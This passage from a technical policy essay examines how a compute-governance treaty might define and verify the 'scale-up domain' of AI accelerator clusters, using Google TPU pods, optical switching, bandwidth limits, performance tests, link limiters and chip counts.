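| TPU v5p | 8,960 | Optical switches | 600 |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | Optical switches | 600 |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | Optical switches | About 1,200 |

The TPU 8t figure follows from Google's statement that the chip has twice Ironwood's scale-up bandwidth. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) confirms that every system from TPU v4 to TPU 8t uses 64-chip cubes and optical switches.

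Google also announced the TPU 8i in April, a chip mainly for running trained models. Copper wires connect the chips in groups of 32, and optical switches join 36 groups into a pod of 1,152 chips. Up to 1,024 of them are active at once. Data crosses at most seven links between any two chips, compared with 16 in a torus of 1,024. A rule that capped domains at 1,024 chips would have to specify whether idle chips count.

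TPU pods are also hard to classify under a rule based on memory access. Jouppi and colleagues (2026) describe Ironwood's 1.77 petabytes of accelerator memory as directly addressable across the whole pod. Since TPU v2, however, a chip has been able to write to another chip's memory but not read from it. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper on operating TPU v4, calls the same kind of transfer RDMA, which would make it message passing. Under such a rule, a pod could therefore count as one domain by the first paper's description but not by the second's.

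### How software forms a slice

A job on a TPU pod runs on a slice, a set of chips with a torus of its own. The user requests a shape, such as 8 × 8 × 16 chips. Google's scheduling software, Borg, picks enough free cubes, which can be anywhere in the pod. Another program, the Pod Manager, works out which cube faces must be connected, compares this with the current mirror settings, and sends the switches the necessary changes. Software on the host machines then checks the hardware, maps each chip's neighbours and sets up the routes. Jobs smaller than one cube need no optical switching, because software divides the copper-wired links inside the rack.

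Each slice has exclusive use of its ICI links. In their 2023 paper, Jouppi and colleagues described slices as separated by an air gap, since no optical circuit connects one slice to another. Zu and colleagues nevertheless call the whole TPU v4 pod one ICI domain, in which any two chips can exchange data. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the mirrors currently keep the slices apart but could be reset to connect them.

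The two can differ greatly in size. The 2023 paper lists the slices that users ran on TPU v4 during one day in November 2022, omitting shapes that made up less than 0.1% of the total. About 60% had 128 chips or fewer, and the largest had 3,072. No slice on the list used all 4,096 chips, partly because a job of that size would leave no spare cubes to replace a failed one. Ironwood has 9,216 chips for the same reason, which leaves 16 cubes spare when four jobs of 2,048 chips are running. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* reports that Google's production jobs use slices of up to 8,192 chips.

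Slices also change often. Zu and colleagues report many tens of thousands of circuit changes per pod per day. Even 20,000 a day would average one every four seconds, although they come in bursts as jobs start and stop, so an inspector's record of the switch settings could be out of date before the visit ended.

### Virgo and the edge of the pod

*Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) draws the line between scale-up and scale-out at the edge of the pod. It describes three networks. ICI connects the chips inside a pod. Virgo, a new network with two tiers of switches, carries RDMA traffic between pods. Jupiter, an older network, connects the chips to storage and to other sites. Siman-Tov and Singh say the three operate as "one unified compute domain", so a treaty that used "domain" without defining it could refer to either the pod or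 the whole installation.

One Virgo network can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips with a bisection bandwidth of 47 petabits per second, which is the capacity between one half of the network and the other. Each chip can therefore send about 88 GB/s to the other half if this figure counts traffic in one direction, or about 44 GB/s if it counts both. The 1,200 GB/s inside the pod is about 14 or 27 times higher, so either figure would easily satisfy a rule that put the boundary at a fivefold drop in bandwidth.

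The drop disappears for some kinds of traffic, because most of a torus's bandwidth is between neighbours. Ironwood's pod can carry 76,800 GB/s from one half to the other, or about 17 GB/s for each chip in the sending half. TPU 8t doubles the link speed, which would give about 33 GB/s per chip if its pod has a similar shape. By this estimate, two chips in opposite halves of a busy TPU 8t pod might communicate faster over Virgo than over ICI. An inspector who tested distant pairs of chips could conclude that the scale-up network was slower.

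A training run can be larger than one pod. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, in more than one data centre, by giving each pod a copy of the model. The 2026 paper by Jouppi and colleagues reports that productive work took 93% of the running time. Amin Vahdat, a Google infrastructure executive, said in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* that many jobs use tens of thousands of chips. Google Cloud says its software can join several Virgo networks into one training cluster of more than a million TPUs. It also offers Virgo for up to 960,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, whose scale-up domains have only 72 chips each, so the size of a scale-up domain cannot be inferred from the scale-out network that connects it to others.

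### One pod in two states

A full TPU v4 pod has 64 racks, 4,096 chips and 6,144 optical links running to 48 switches. The mirror settings in those switches determine how the pod's cubes connect. In one setting, the pod is a single torus with 16 chips along each edge, and each switch holds 64 circuits that each connect one cube to the next along the same axis.

In the second state, the pod is 64 separate cubes. Each switch still holds 64 circuits, but every circuit now connects opposite faces of the same cube. These circuits close the rings inside the rack, so each cube becomes its own small torus.

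| What the inspector checks | One torus of 4,096 chips | 64 separate cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Racks, chips and fibres | 64 racks, 4,096 chips, 6,144 optical links | The same |
| Circuits in use | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Where a circuit leads | To a different cube | Back to the same cube |
| One-way ICI bandwidth per chip | 300 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| ICI bandwidth leaving each cube, per chip | 75 GB/s | None |
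| Other chips within reach over ICI | 4,095 | 63 |

An inspector walking through the hall could not tell the two states apart, even by counting the fibres carrying light. In the first state, each chip has an average of 225 GB/s of bandwidth that stays inside its cube and 75 GB/s that leaves it, a drop of only a factor of 3. Under a rule that sets the boundary at a fivefold drop, the pod would be one domain in the first state and 64 domains in the second.

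To tell the two states apart, the inspector needs to know where the circuits lead. The switches' port settings show this directly. The inspector could also run the program that maps each chip's neighbours, which would find 4,096 chips in the first state and 64 in the second, whichever chip it started from. Both methods rely on the owner's software. A more independent check would be to send a test signal into a fibre from one rack and see which rack it reaches. A random sample of fibres would probably be enough.

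The result would be valid only at that moment. Suppose an owner trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 405B in each cube of an Ironwood pod and let the copies exchange parameter changes only occasionally. A full set of changes is about 810 GB, and the 96 links leaving a cube can carry 9,600 GB/s, so at their rated speed a cube could send its changes in less than a tenth of a second. The owner could keep the cubes disconnected nearly all day, connect them briefly for each exchange, and pass most random inspections.

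On Google's TPU v4, each job keeps one arrangement of links from start to finish, and setting up the links again would delay every exchange. But the 2023 paper notes that the optical switches do not require a fixed arrangement, so the limit comes from the software.

Separating the cubes also leaves the data-centre network unchanged, so a treaty would still need to cap bandwidth there, for example at Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB/s per pod.

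### Switches inside the cable ends

Google's design concentrates the switching in 48 boxes per TPU v4 pod. *InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu et al., 2025) proposes spreading it across the whole data centre by putting a small optical switch inside each transceiver, the module at the end of a fibre that converts between electrical signals and light. The design is now called InfiniteHBD, where HBD stands for "high-bandwidth domain".

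Each module can send its light down one of two fibres to other servers, or loop it back into its own server. To choose a path, it splits the light in two and slightly heats one branch, which changes how the halves recombine and so where the light comes out. Switching paths takes less than a millisecond, and the chosen path gets the module's full bandwidth.

The servers form a long line. To create a domain, the software picks a stretch of the line and sets the modules at both ends to loop back, closing it into a ring. The second fibre leads past the neighbouring server to the one beyond, so a ring can skip a failed machine. In principle, the ring can be any size up to the whole data centre.

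A ring suits tensor parallelism, where chips pass partial results to their neighbours, but not expert parallelism, where any chip may need to send data to any other. Shou and colleagues argue that tensor parallelism can also handle mixture-of-experts models. In their simulation of a 1.1-trillion-parameter model, tensor parallelism used 31.2% of the chips' peak computing speed. Expert parallelism used slightly more than that when the load on the experts was perfectly even, and 29.8% when it was moderately uneven.

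The hardware evidence is limited. Shou and colleagues connected 32 GPUs in a ring using ordinary optical modules, then rearranged them by hand into rings of 16. The GPUs used about 77% of the ring's bandwidth at both sizes, compared with 82% in an eight-GPU H100 server. A separate test board held the controller and an early version of the optical chip, but not the matrix that does part of the switching. The tests showed that rings of 16 and 32 GPUs perform similarly, but not that the modules could switch between them in a working cluster.

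The larger results come from simulations based on a 160-day record of faults in a cluster of about 3,000 GPUs. With jobs that needed groups of 32 chips, InfiniteHBD left 0.44% of the GPUs idle, compared with 9.67% for Nvidia's NVL72 and 10.3% for TPU v4's cubes. Much of the NVL72 figure comes from assuming that operators hold back one chip in nine as a spare. Some of the researchers work for Lightelligence, an optical-chip company with an interest in the result.

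This design would be much harder for an inspector to check than a TPU pod. By its specifications, a cluster of 2,880 GPUs would need more than 11,000 of these modules, each with its own setting and no central switch to read it from. Optical links may also move inside the server. Vijaya Kumar, Devraj and colleagues (2024) built a prototype that connects a server's chips by light. If such links became switchable, even the eight-chip server might no longer be a fixed unit.

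### Counting what is connected or what could be

Domain membership is configurable in systems like these, so a rule has to specify whether it counts the chips that the switches connect now or all the chips they could connect.

Counting current connections matches how operators use the machines. A TPU v4 pod running nothing larger than 128-chip slices would comply with a cap of 128, the size of Scher and Thiergart's pod. The owner would need a continuous record of every switch setting to prove that the switches had never connected a larger slice between inspections.

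Google's software already produces much of that record. Zu and colleagues describe a database of every rack, switch and cable, and a Pod Manager that keeps the current settings and saves copies elsewhere. Because the owner could edit all of it, a verification agency would want each switch to send its settings, timestamped and digitally signed, to a recorder that the agency controlled. A TPU v4 pod has 48 switches, which is a manageable number. The agency would still need to send test signals through a sample of the connections, in case someone had tampered with a switch's reports or moved a fibre.

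Counting possible connections needs no such record. An optical circuit can only join two ports on the same switch, so the inspector would treat racks whose fibres run to a common switch as one domain. A TPU v4 pod would count as 4,096 chips however its mirrors were set, until someone moved a cable. But a cap of 128 chips would then prohibit the whole pod, including the small jobs that make up most of its use. The same method would treat a whole data centre using InfiniteHBD as one domain, even if no job ever used more than 64 chips.

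The American chip rule of 2022 involved a similar choice over link speeds, and Nvidia complied by blowing fuses in its chips. The equivalent for a TPU pod would be to remove the optical switches and connect each cube's opposite faces with short fibres. This would take 48 fibres per cube, or 3,072 for the pod, and inspectors could seal the connectors. The owner could also unplug the cubes, but without the wraparound links each would lose about half its bandwidth for common exchanges such as adding up gradients.

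Sealing would make it harder for operators to use the switches to work around failures. The 2023 paper estimates that large slices would need host machines that work 99.9% of the time if the connections were fixed, but only 99% with optical switches. The lost flexibility would matter little for separate cubes, since a broken machine affects only its own rack. If inspectors sealed the cubes in pairs to make pods of 128 chips, a fault in one cube could leave the other without its partner until the inspectors returned to approve a replacement.

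A treaty could combine the two approaches by counting every chip that the owner could connect without breaking a seal. An unsealed TPU v4 pod would count as 4,096 chips, and the same pod with sealed fibre loops would count as 64 domains of 64 chips each. The treaty would have to specify which parts inspectors may seal, how often they check the seals, and who may break one when a machine fails.

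## Which definitions of a boundary survive the cases

In the H100 server, five features changed together at the edge of the scale-up domain: the protocol, the way chips exchange data, the enclosure, the list of members and the bandwidth per chip. In each of the newer systems, only some of these features change at the edge.

| System | Chips in the domain | Inside, GB/s per chip | Outside, GB/s per chip | Bandwidth step | Protocol inside | Enclosure | Is membership fixed? |
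|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 450 | 50 | 9 | NVLink | Server | Yes |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,800 | 200 | 9 | NVLink | Rack | Yes |
| Nvidia NVL576 (planned) | 576 | Not announced | Not announced | Unknown | NVLink | Eight racks | Until someone moves the optical cables |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 1,800 | 200 or 300 | 9 or 6 | Infinity Fabric over Ethernet | Rack | No, software can divide it |
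| Intel Gaudi 3 | 8 | 525 | 75 | 7 | RDMA over Ethernet | Server | Yes |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Up to 6,144 | 1,400 | No separate network | None | Microsoft's transport over Ethernet | Many racks | Until someone moves the cables |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 108 to 206 | About 40 | 3 to 5 | UnifiedBus | 16 racks | No, software can divide it |
| Huawei Atlas 950 (planned) | 8,192 | About 1,000 | Unknown | 3.5 at 64 chips, 17 at 1,024 | UnifiedBus | Many racks | Unknown |
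| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | About 1,200 | 44 or 88 | 27 or 14 | ICI | Many racks | No, optical switches change it |

All speeds are one-way. The CloudMatrix figures are measurements of expert traffic, except for the outside speed, which is estimated from Nvidia's H800. The Atlas row assumes that Huawei follows its UB-Mesh design.

The protocol no longer identifies the boundary, because Helios, Gaudi 3 and Maia 200 all run Ethernet inside their domains. Memory access does not identify it for Gaudi 3, whose chips use message passing both within and between servers. The enclosure no longer identifies it either, because Google and Huawei have built single domains that span many racks. The hardware no longer fixes which chips belong to a domain, since software can regroup the chips in TPU pods, Helios racks and CloudMatrix systems. Bandwidth still drops at the edge of most domains in the table,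 but Maia 200 has no outer edge to measure and Huawei's design has more than one.

Not all H100 servers match the first row. *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes servers with four H100s instead of eight, joined directly without a switch. Each chip can send 450 GB/s in total to the other three, but only 150 GB/s to any one of them, and has a 50 GB/s adapter to the outside. The step in bandwidth is a factor of 9 if an inspector adds up the links, and 3 if they time transfers between pairs of chips.

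Researchers also disagree about what "scale-up" means. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, require a physical enclosure, typically a server or a rack, which would rule out the sixteen racks of a CloudMatrix. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) puts scale-up networks at hundreds of chips and scale-out networks at many millions, and argues that RDMA over a scale-out network gives only the illusion of scale-up. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) uses "scale-up" for the network of a whole training cluster, up to about 50 kilometres in radius. A treaty that used "scale-up" without defining it could apply to one rack or to a small region.

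The standards do not supply a fixed size limit either. UALink and the first version of Scale-Up Ethernet stop at 1,024 accelerators. Xu and colleagues report that the base specification for its successor, SUE-T, came out in October 2026 and allows about 16,000, although nobody has shown a working domain of that size. ESUN 1.0, which they date to March 2026, permits more than one tier of switches.

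### A limit on outward bandwidth

Bandwidth comes closest to what the drafters of a treaty care about, since slow links are what make joint training difficult. Outward bandwidth turns it into a rule that does not depend on the name of a protocol. For a group of n chips,

outward bandwidth = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) ÷ n

where c₁ to cₘ are the rated one-way capacities of all the links with one end inside the group and the other end outside it. A switch that serves only this group counts as part of it, so the links between the chips and that switch are internal.

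Every chip belongs to a series of nested groups: the chip alone, the chips that share its first tier of switches, the chips that share its second tier, and so on. The rule defines a chip's domain as the smallest of these groups whose outward bandwidth is at or below a limit, L.

Suppose each chip can send 800 GB/s into a rack of 64 chips. Each rack can send 400 GB/s per chip into a row of 16 racks, or 1,024 chips. The row can send 100 GB/s per chip to the rest of the data centre.

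| Group | Chips | Outward bandwidth, GB/s per chip | The same without the row switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| Rack | 64 | 400 | 100 |
| Row | 1,024 | 100 | No such group |

With L at 500, the single chip exceeds the limit and the rack does not, so the domain has 64 chips. With L at 300, the rack exceeds the limit too, so the domain is the row of 1,024 chips. If the owner connected each rack straight to the data centre at 100 GB/s per chip, without row switches, any L from 100 to just under 800 would give a domain of 64 chips.

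The boundary therefore lasts longer when the gap between the speeds of the links inside and outside it is larger. Without the row switches, outside links could become eight times faster before they matched the links inside. With the row switches, links leaving the rack could only double in speed before they did. If the speeds of both networks double every 18 months, as SemiAnalysis estimates, a fixed L could hold the boundary for at most four and a half years in the first case and a year and a half in the second.

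The same arithmetic gives the range of L that would place the boundary at a particular edge in real machines. L must be at least the group's own outward bandwidth and less than that of the next smaller group. If the smaller group is a single chip, its outward bandwidth includes its scale-out links.

| Group | Chips | L must be at least | L must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 50 | 500 |
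| Gaudi 3 server | 8 | 75 | 600 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Helios with three adapters per chip | 72 | 300 | 2,100 |
| TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | About 90 | About 390 |
| Atlas 950, one rack | 64 | About 220 | About 1,000 |
| Atlas 950, one pod | 1,024 | About 56 | About 220 |

A limit of 350 GB/s would match the vendor's boundary in the first five rows. It would split the Atlas 950 into racks of 64 chips, although Huawei describes 8,192 chips as a single machine. The TPU 8t pod would remain one domain of 9,600 chips, because each of its 64-chip cubes has about 300 GB/s per chip to other cubes plus up to 88 GB/s per chip to the scale-out network. Google's cube and Huawei's rack differ in outward bandwidth by less than a factor of two, but the resulting domains differ in size by a factor of 150. The rule could not be applied to Maia 200 until Microsoft published the bandwidth between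 its two tiers of switches.

A limit of 350 GB/s per chip would not last long. If the outside bandwidth of an Nvidia rack doubled once more, from 200 to 400 GB/s per chip, the rule would merge the rack with every other rack on the same scale-out switches. The limit also fits older machines badly. A TPU v4 chip has only 300 GB/s of ICI links in total, so each chip would probably count as its own domain.

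A regulator could avoid the revisions by setting L as a fraction of each chip's own speed, such as a fifth. Nvidia's ratio of inside to outside bandwidth was 9 for the H100 server and is 9 again for the Vera Rubin rack, so a ratio would not have needed revising between those two systems. But a fifth of 1,800 GB/s is 360 GB/s, which is in the range Xu and colleagues estimate for tensor parallelism in Llama 3.1 405B. An owner could comply with the ratio and still link racks fast enough to work as one machine.

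### Machines without switch tiers

The rule considers only groups that share a tier of switches. This restriction matters most for a torus like Google's, where each chip connects to its neighbours. A cubic block of a TPU v4 pod with k chips along each edge contains k³ chips and has 6k² outward links of 50 GB/s, so its outward bandwidth per chip is 300 ÷ k GB/s. That is 75 GB/s for a 64-chip block and 37.5 GB/s for a 512-chip block. The bandwidth per chip declines smoothly as the block grows, so there is no sudden drop to mark where a group ends.

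If the owner could declare any group of chips a domain, they could declare one pod to be two domains and meet a very strict limit on the bandwidth between them without changing the machine. An article in Signal Integrity Journal proposes measuring clusters by the number of physical links that cross the smallest cut dividing them in two, and gives that number as 2 × N^(2/3) for a three-dimensional torus of N chips. A torus of 4,096 chips has 512 such links, which at 50 GB/s each provide only 12.5 GB/s for each of the 2,048 chips in the sending half.

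The rule therefore has to name the groups in advance. For Google's pods, the copper-wired cube would be one tier and the optical switches the next. Gaudi 3 servers also have no internal switch, so their eight directly linked chips would have to count as a tier too.

The journal proposes its measure for engineers, but its reasons also apply to inspectors. Benchmarks of a running system depend on routing, congestion and software as well as hardware capacity, and vendors can inflate their totals by choosing a favorable cut. Counting physical links avoids both problems and does not depend on the protocol.

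Inspectors could use the count alongside outward bandwidth, which does not measure how well a group is connected internally. A Vera Rubin rack and a TPU 8t pod would both be single domains under a limit of 350. Each chip in one half of the rack can send 1,800 GB/s to the other half, compared with about 33 GB/s in the pod, an estimate based on Google's previous generation.

### Defining a domain by performance

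Xu and colleagues define a scale-up network by whether it serves a given model well enough, which an inspector can't check without knowing the owner's model. A treaty could avoid this problem by publishing a reference job. The inspector would run it on larger and larger groups of chips, and the scale-up domain would end where the job slowed by more than a stated amount, say 10%. Protocols, enclosures and switch tiers would not matter, and the owner could not change the result by renaming the network.

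The answer would depend largely on which job is chosen. Xu and colleagues list, for four published configurations, how many chips hold one working copy of a model.

| Reference job | Chips for one copy of the model |
|---|---|
| Answering users with Llama 3.1 405B | 16 |
| Reading prompts with DeepSeek-V3 | 32 |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 128 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 |

These numbers describe how engineers divided the work among chips, which did not necessarily share a scale-up network. DeepSeek's 1,024 chips, for example, were in servers of eight.

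Software affects the result even when the hardware and the model stay the same. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) reports measurements on one NVL72 rack, with a model's experts spread over groups of 8 to 64 chips. Each chip sends tokens to the experts and receives the results. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and one token per chip, a method that makes each chip wait for a separate signal from every other chip took 43.0 microseconds (µs) for this round trip in the smallest group and 47.6 µs in the largest, an increase of almost 11%. A method without those signals took between 16.6 and 17.8 µs, a spread of about 7%. With a tolerance of 10%, the inspector would count all 64 chips as one domain using the second method and fewer using the first.

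The time for a whole layer, including the experts' calculations, follows a different pattern again. When each chip handled 128 tokens, the layer took 182 µs on 8 chips and 103 µs on 64, because each chip in the larger group held 6 experts instead of 48. Larger groups did not reduce the work per chip when each chip handled a single token or a very large batch. A regulator who used the 128-token case would conclude that 8 chips were far too few, but the other two cases would give no reason to prefer 64.

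Training studies are no more consistent. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a mixture-of-experts model, says the team did not spread the experts over several chips because doing so made training slower. Training on long texts already gave each chip enough work to run efficiently. With a job like this, the test would find no expert traffic to slow down at the edge of a domain.

*MoFa* (2025) directly compares domains of 32 to 256 chips, using a mathematical model of training instead of real clusters. The model adds up the time for each training step from measured speeds for calculations and data transfers. Its prediction for DeepSeek-V3 on 128 real accelerators was within about 2.3% of the actual time. The researchers then used it to find the best way to train DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 to 8,192 accelerators.

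The time per step differed by less than 4% across all the domain sizes, and enlarging a domain helped less as the domain grew. The best configurations spread the experts over 128 or 256 chips, so much of the expert traffic crossed the edge of the smaller domains. The simulated software kept calculating while data was in transit, which hid some of the delay from this traffic and favours small domains. A performance test with a 5% tolerance would not detect an edge at 32 chips on these clusters.

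A job can also slow down without any change in its links. Devraj and colleagues recorded about 300,000 exchanges while training four language models on servers with four or eight Nvidia chips. An exchange cannot finish until every chip has contributed, and the chips reached the same exchange hundreds or thousands of microseconds apart. In a domain of eight chips, waiting for the slowest one took up nearly 40% of the time spent on tensor-parallel exchanges.

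Most of this delay, 78%, came from small differences in how long identical matrix multiplications took on different chips. The slowest chip kept changing, so replacing any one chip would not have helped. Locking the chips' clock speeds reduced the delay but slowed training by up to 14%.

The wait grows with the size of the group, because a larger group is more likely to include a chip that is running late. Devraj and colleagues modelled the consequences for a domain of n chips that share a fixed amount of switch capacity, C. In simplified form, the time for one training step is

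time = T₀ + n × Q ÷ C + Qₒ ÷ (n × Bₒ) + τ(n)

T₀ is the calculation time, Q the data each chip sends inside the domain, Qₒ the data the whole domain sends outside, and Bₒ each chip's outside bandwidth. As n increases, the second term grows because more chips share the switches, and the third shrinks because more chips share the outside traffic. The last term, τ(n), is the waiting time, which grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n.

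For Llama 3 70B and a switch capacity of 518 TB/s, the best domain size in the simulation was 56 chips, or 96 if waiting time was left out. Dividing each layer among eight chips instead of four reduced the best size with waiting to 48. These results were extrapolated from servers of eight H200s, although the predicted variation in calculation times was checked on up to 128 chips. Communication time changed little around the best size, so a tolerance of 10% would include a wide range of domain sizes.

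These results mean that the performance definition gives no stable boundary. Bigger groups of chips wait longer even on a perfectly uniform network, so an inspector could find a slowdown in the middle of a rack. The result would also shift between chip generations. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) calculates that Vera Rubin raises computing speed by a factor of 3.5 over the GB300 but scale-up bandwidth by only 1.67, while Nvidia's figures imply that bandwidth doubled. On either figure, the same job would spend more of its time communicating. An owner could also install slow software to make the domain measure smaller, unless the inspector supplied a well-tuned version for every type of chip.

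### Limiting the links around a declared group

With an imposed boundary, the owner declares a group of chips up to a permitted size, and the verifier limits every link that leaves the group. Even a loose cap creates a very large drop in bandwidth at the boundary. If a 72-chip Vera Rubin rack could send out only 1 MB/s in total, each chip would have 1,800 GB/s inside the rack and about 14 KB/s leaving it, a factor of about 130 million.

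The verifier first needs a complete inventory of ports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin require the owner to prove that the monitoring covers all links between machines and that nobody has altered the readings. Their prototype covered only the main Ethernet adapter and the PCIe connections, and they note that a full version would have to include every network adapter and the management network.

A Vera Rubin rack has 144 scale-out adapters of 800 Gbit/s, and each of its 18 trays has another 800 Gbit/s for storage and user traffic. Missing a single adapter would defeat the limit, because at 100 GB/s it could send the 810 GB of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B in about eight seconds.

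The inventory also has to cover the scale-up links, because a limiter on Ethernet does not restrict traffic over NVLink or UnifiedBus cables to a neighbouring rack. For most of the systems in the first table, it is cheapest to put the limiters around the vendor's whole domain. Where the permitted group is smaller than that domain, inspectors have to break the domain up, for example by disconnecting CloudMatrix's upper tier of switches or sealing fibre loops on Google's cubes. The imposed boundary therefore works without a definition of scale-up, provided someone traces the scale-up cables.

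The second requirement is that inspectors can check compliance. The owner could falsify readings from ordinary software, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest hardware that cryptographically confirms the readings. With a physical limiter on the cable, inspectors would not need to trust the owner's computers, but they would have to check that no other cable bypassed it.

The limit also needs an exception for loading models. At 1 MB/s, an 810 GB model would take more than nine days to load. Scher and Thiergart propose separate limits for each direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest three other remedies: limiting the total over a longer period, allowing rare bursts, or loading the model first onto a server the verifier trusts, where the verifier would check the file before passing it to the chips.

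The loss to users depends on the group size. In *MoFa*'s results, training groups of 32 were almost as fast as groups of 256, as long as the links between the groups stayed fast. An imposed limit removes those links, so every permitted job has to fit inside one group. The largest serving group in Huawei's CloudMatrix experiment had 160 chips, too many for Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128. The groups that read prompts would also have to share a pod with the group that wrote the replies, because they send it large intermediate results.

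Smaller groups also leave more chips idle. In Zuo and colleagues' simulation of future demand, a system of 224 chips had less than 85% of them in use when jobs needed blocks of 11.3 chips on average. They also found that the network cost per chip stays nearly constant as the system grows, so an owner would save little by building smaller groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that the monitoring software would take one person about two weeks, but tamper-resistant limiters would cost more. Some operators may already want such limits, because slow outside links also make it harder to steal a model.

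Faster chips alone do not weaken the limit much. If a new chip answers users twice as quickly, legitimate traffic doubles and the verifier has to double the cap. But a pod of these chips also computes training updates twice as quickly, so it needs twice the bandwidth to share them.

Better training methods are a greater threat. A pod of 128 H100s training Llama 3.1 405B completes an update every 6.2 seconds. If it could compress its changes a hundredfold, to 8.1 GB, it could send them at 1 MB/s every 2 hours and 15 minutes, or about every 1,300 updates. At Scher and Thiergart's stricter cap of 125 KB/s, the interval would be 18 hours, or about 10,500 updates. In their test, Sarbakysh and Moskvin exchanged changes every 500 updates. The 1 MB/s cap would no longer slow the run if a method could train well with exchanges 2.6 times less frequent than that and the compression worked at the same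 time. Nobody has shown this for a model of that size, but a factor of 2.6 is small compared with the original gap of a hundred thousand or more between the two kinds of traffic.

The limit never covered some kinds of training. Besides reinforcement learning, Sarbakysh and Moskvin list methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters. A group can also train any model it can finish alone, so the treaty would need to limit computing power per group as well as the number of chips.

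### Counting every networked chip

A rule could also ignore the boundary between the two networks and count all the chips that any data-centre network connects. It would treat the example cluster as one group with or without row switches, and would give the same result for a TPU pod in either mirror setting.

The strongest reason to do this is that total computing power limits a training run however the chips are linked. Training Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 15.6 trillion × 405 billion). At the 400 trillion operations per second that Scher and Thiergart assume for each H100, a single chip would need about 3,000 years. An owner with 1,000 networked H100s would need three years, and one with 16, the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, would need 188. Slow links can only make these times longer. In *MoFa*'s results, domain size changed the time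 per step by less than 4%, so a regulator who knew only the number of chips would have missed very little.

Chips are also easier to count than links. O'Gara and colleagues note that advanced data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and that only a few companies design and manufacture them. A verification agency could start from the manufacturers' sales records, without needing a cabling plan, a record of switch settings or a list of protocols.

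A rule that counts chips would have to count them in H100-equivalents or total processing performance, because chips differ widely in speed. This also avoids having to decide whether a package with two pieces of silicon is one chip or two. The rule also has to define "networked", but it can set the bandwidth threshold below that of any data-centre link, as MIRI did with 25 Gbit/s. Google's several Virgo networks would then count as one cluster if the links between them exceeded the threshold, which is appropriate because Google trains single models across them.

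An owner could still divide a cluster into small, separate groups that exchange data over the internet. The rule could cover this case by counting all the chips a company owns or rents, wherever they are. Inspectors would then check company records and cloud contracts, and an owner could hide a cluster through shell companies. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could report their own locations securely, which would help inspectors find chips missing from the records, but no such system is in general use.

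The more serious limitation is that a count does not distinguish training from other uses. A low cap on the total would shut down a company that answers users' questions with 100,000 networked chips as well as one that trains a model with the same number. If the treaty is meant to allow the first company to continue, inspectors can use the count to decide where to go, but they need another method to check what the chips are doing. An imposed limit on the links is one such method. The size of the vendor's scale-up domain then matters again, because it determines the smallest group of chips that inspectors can isolate without taking the machine apart.
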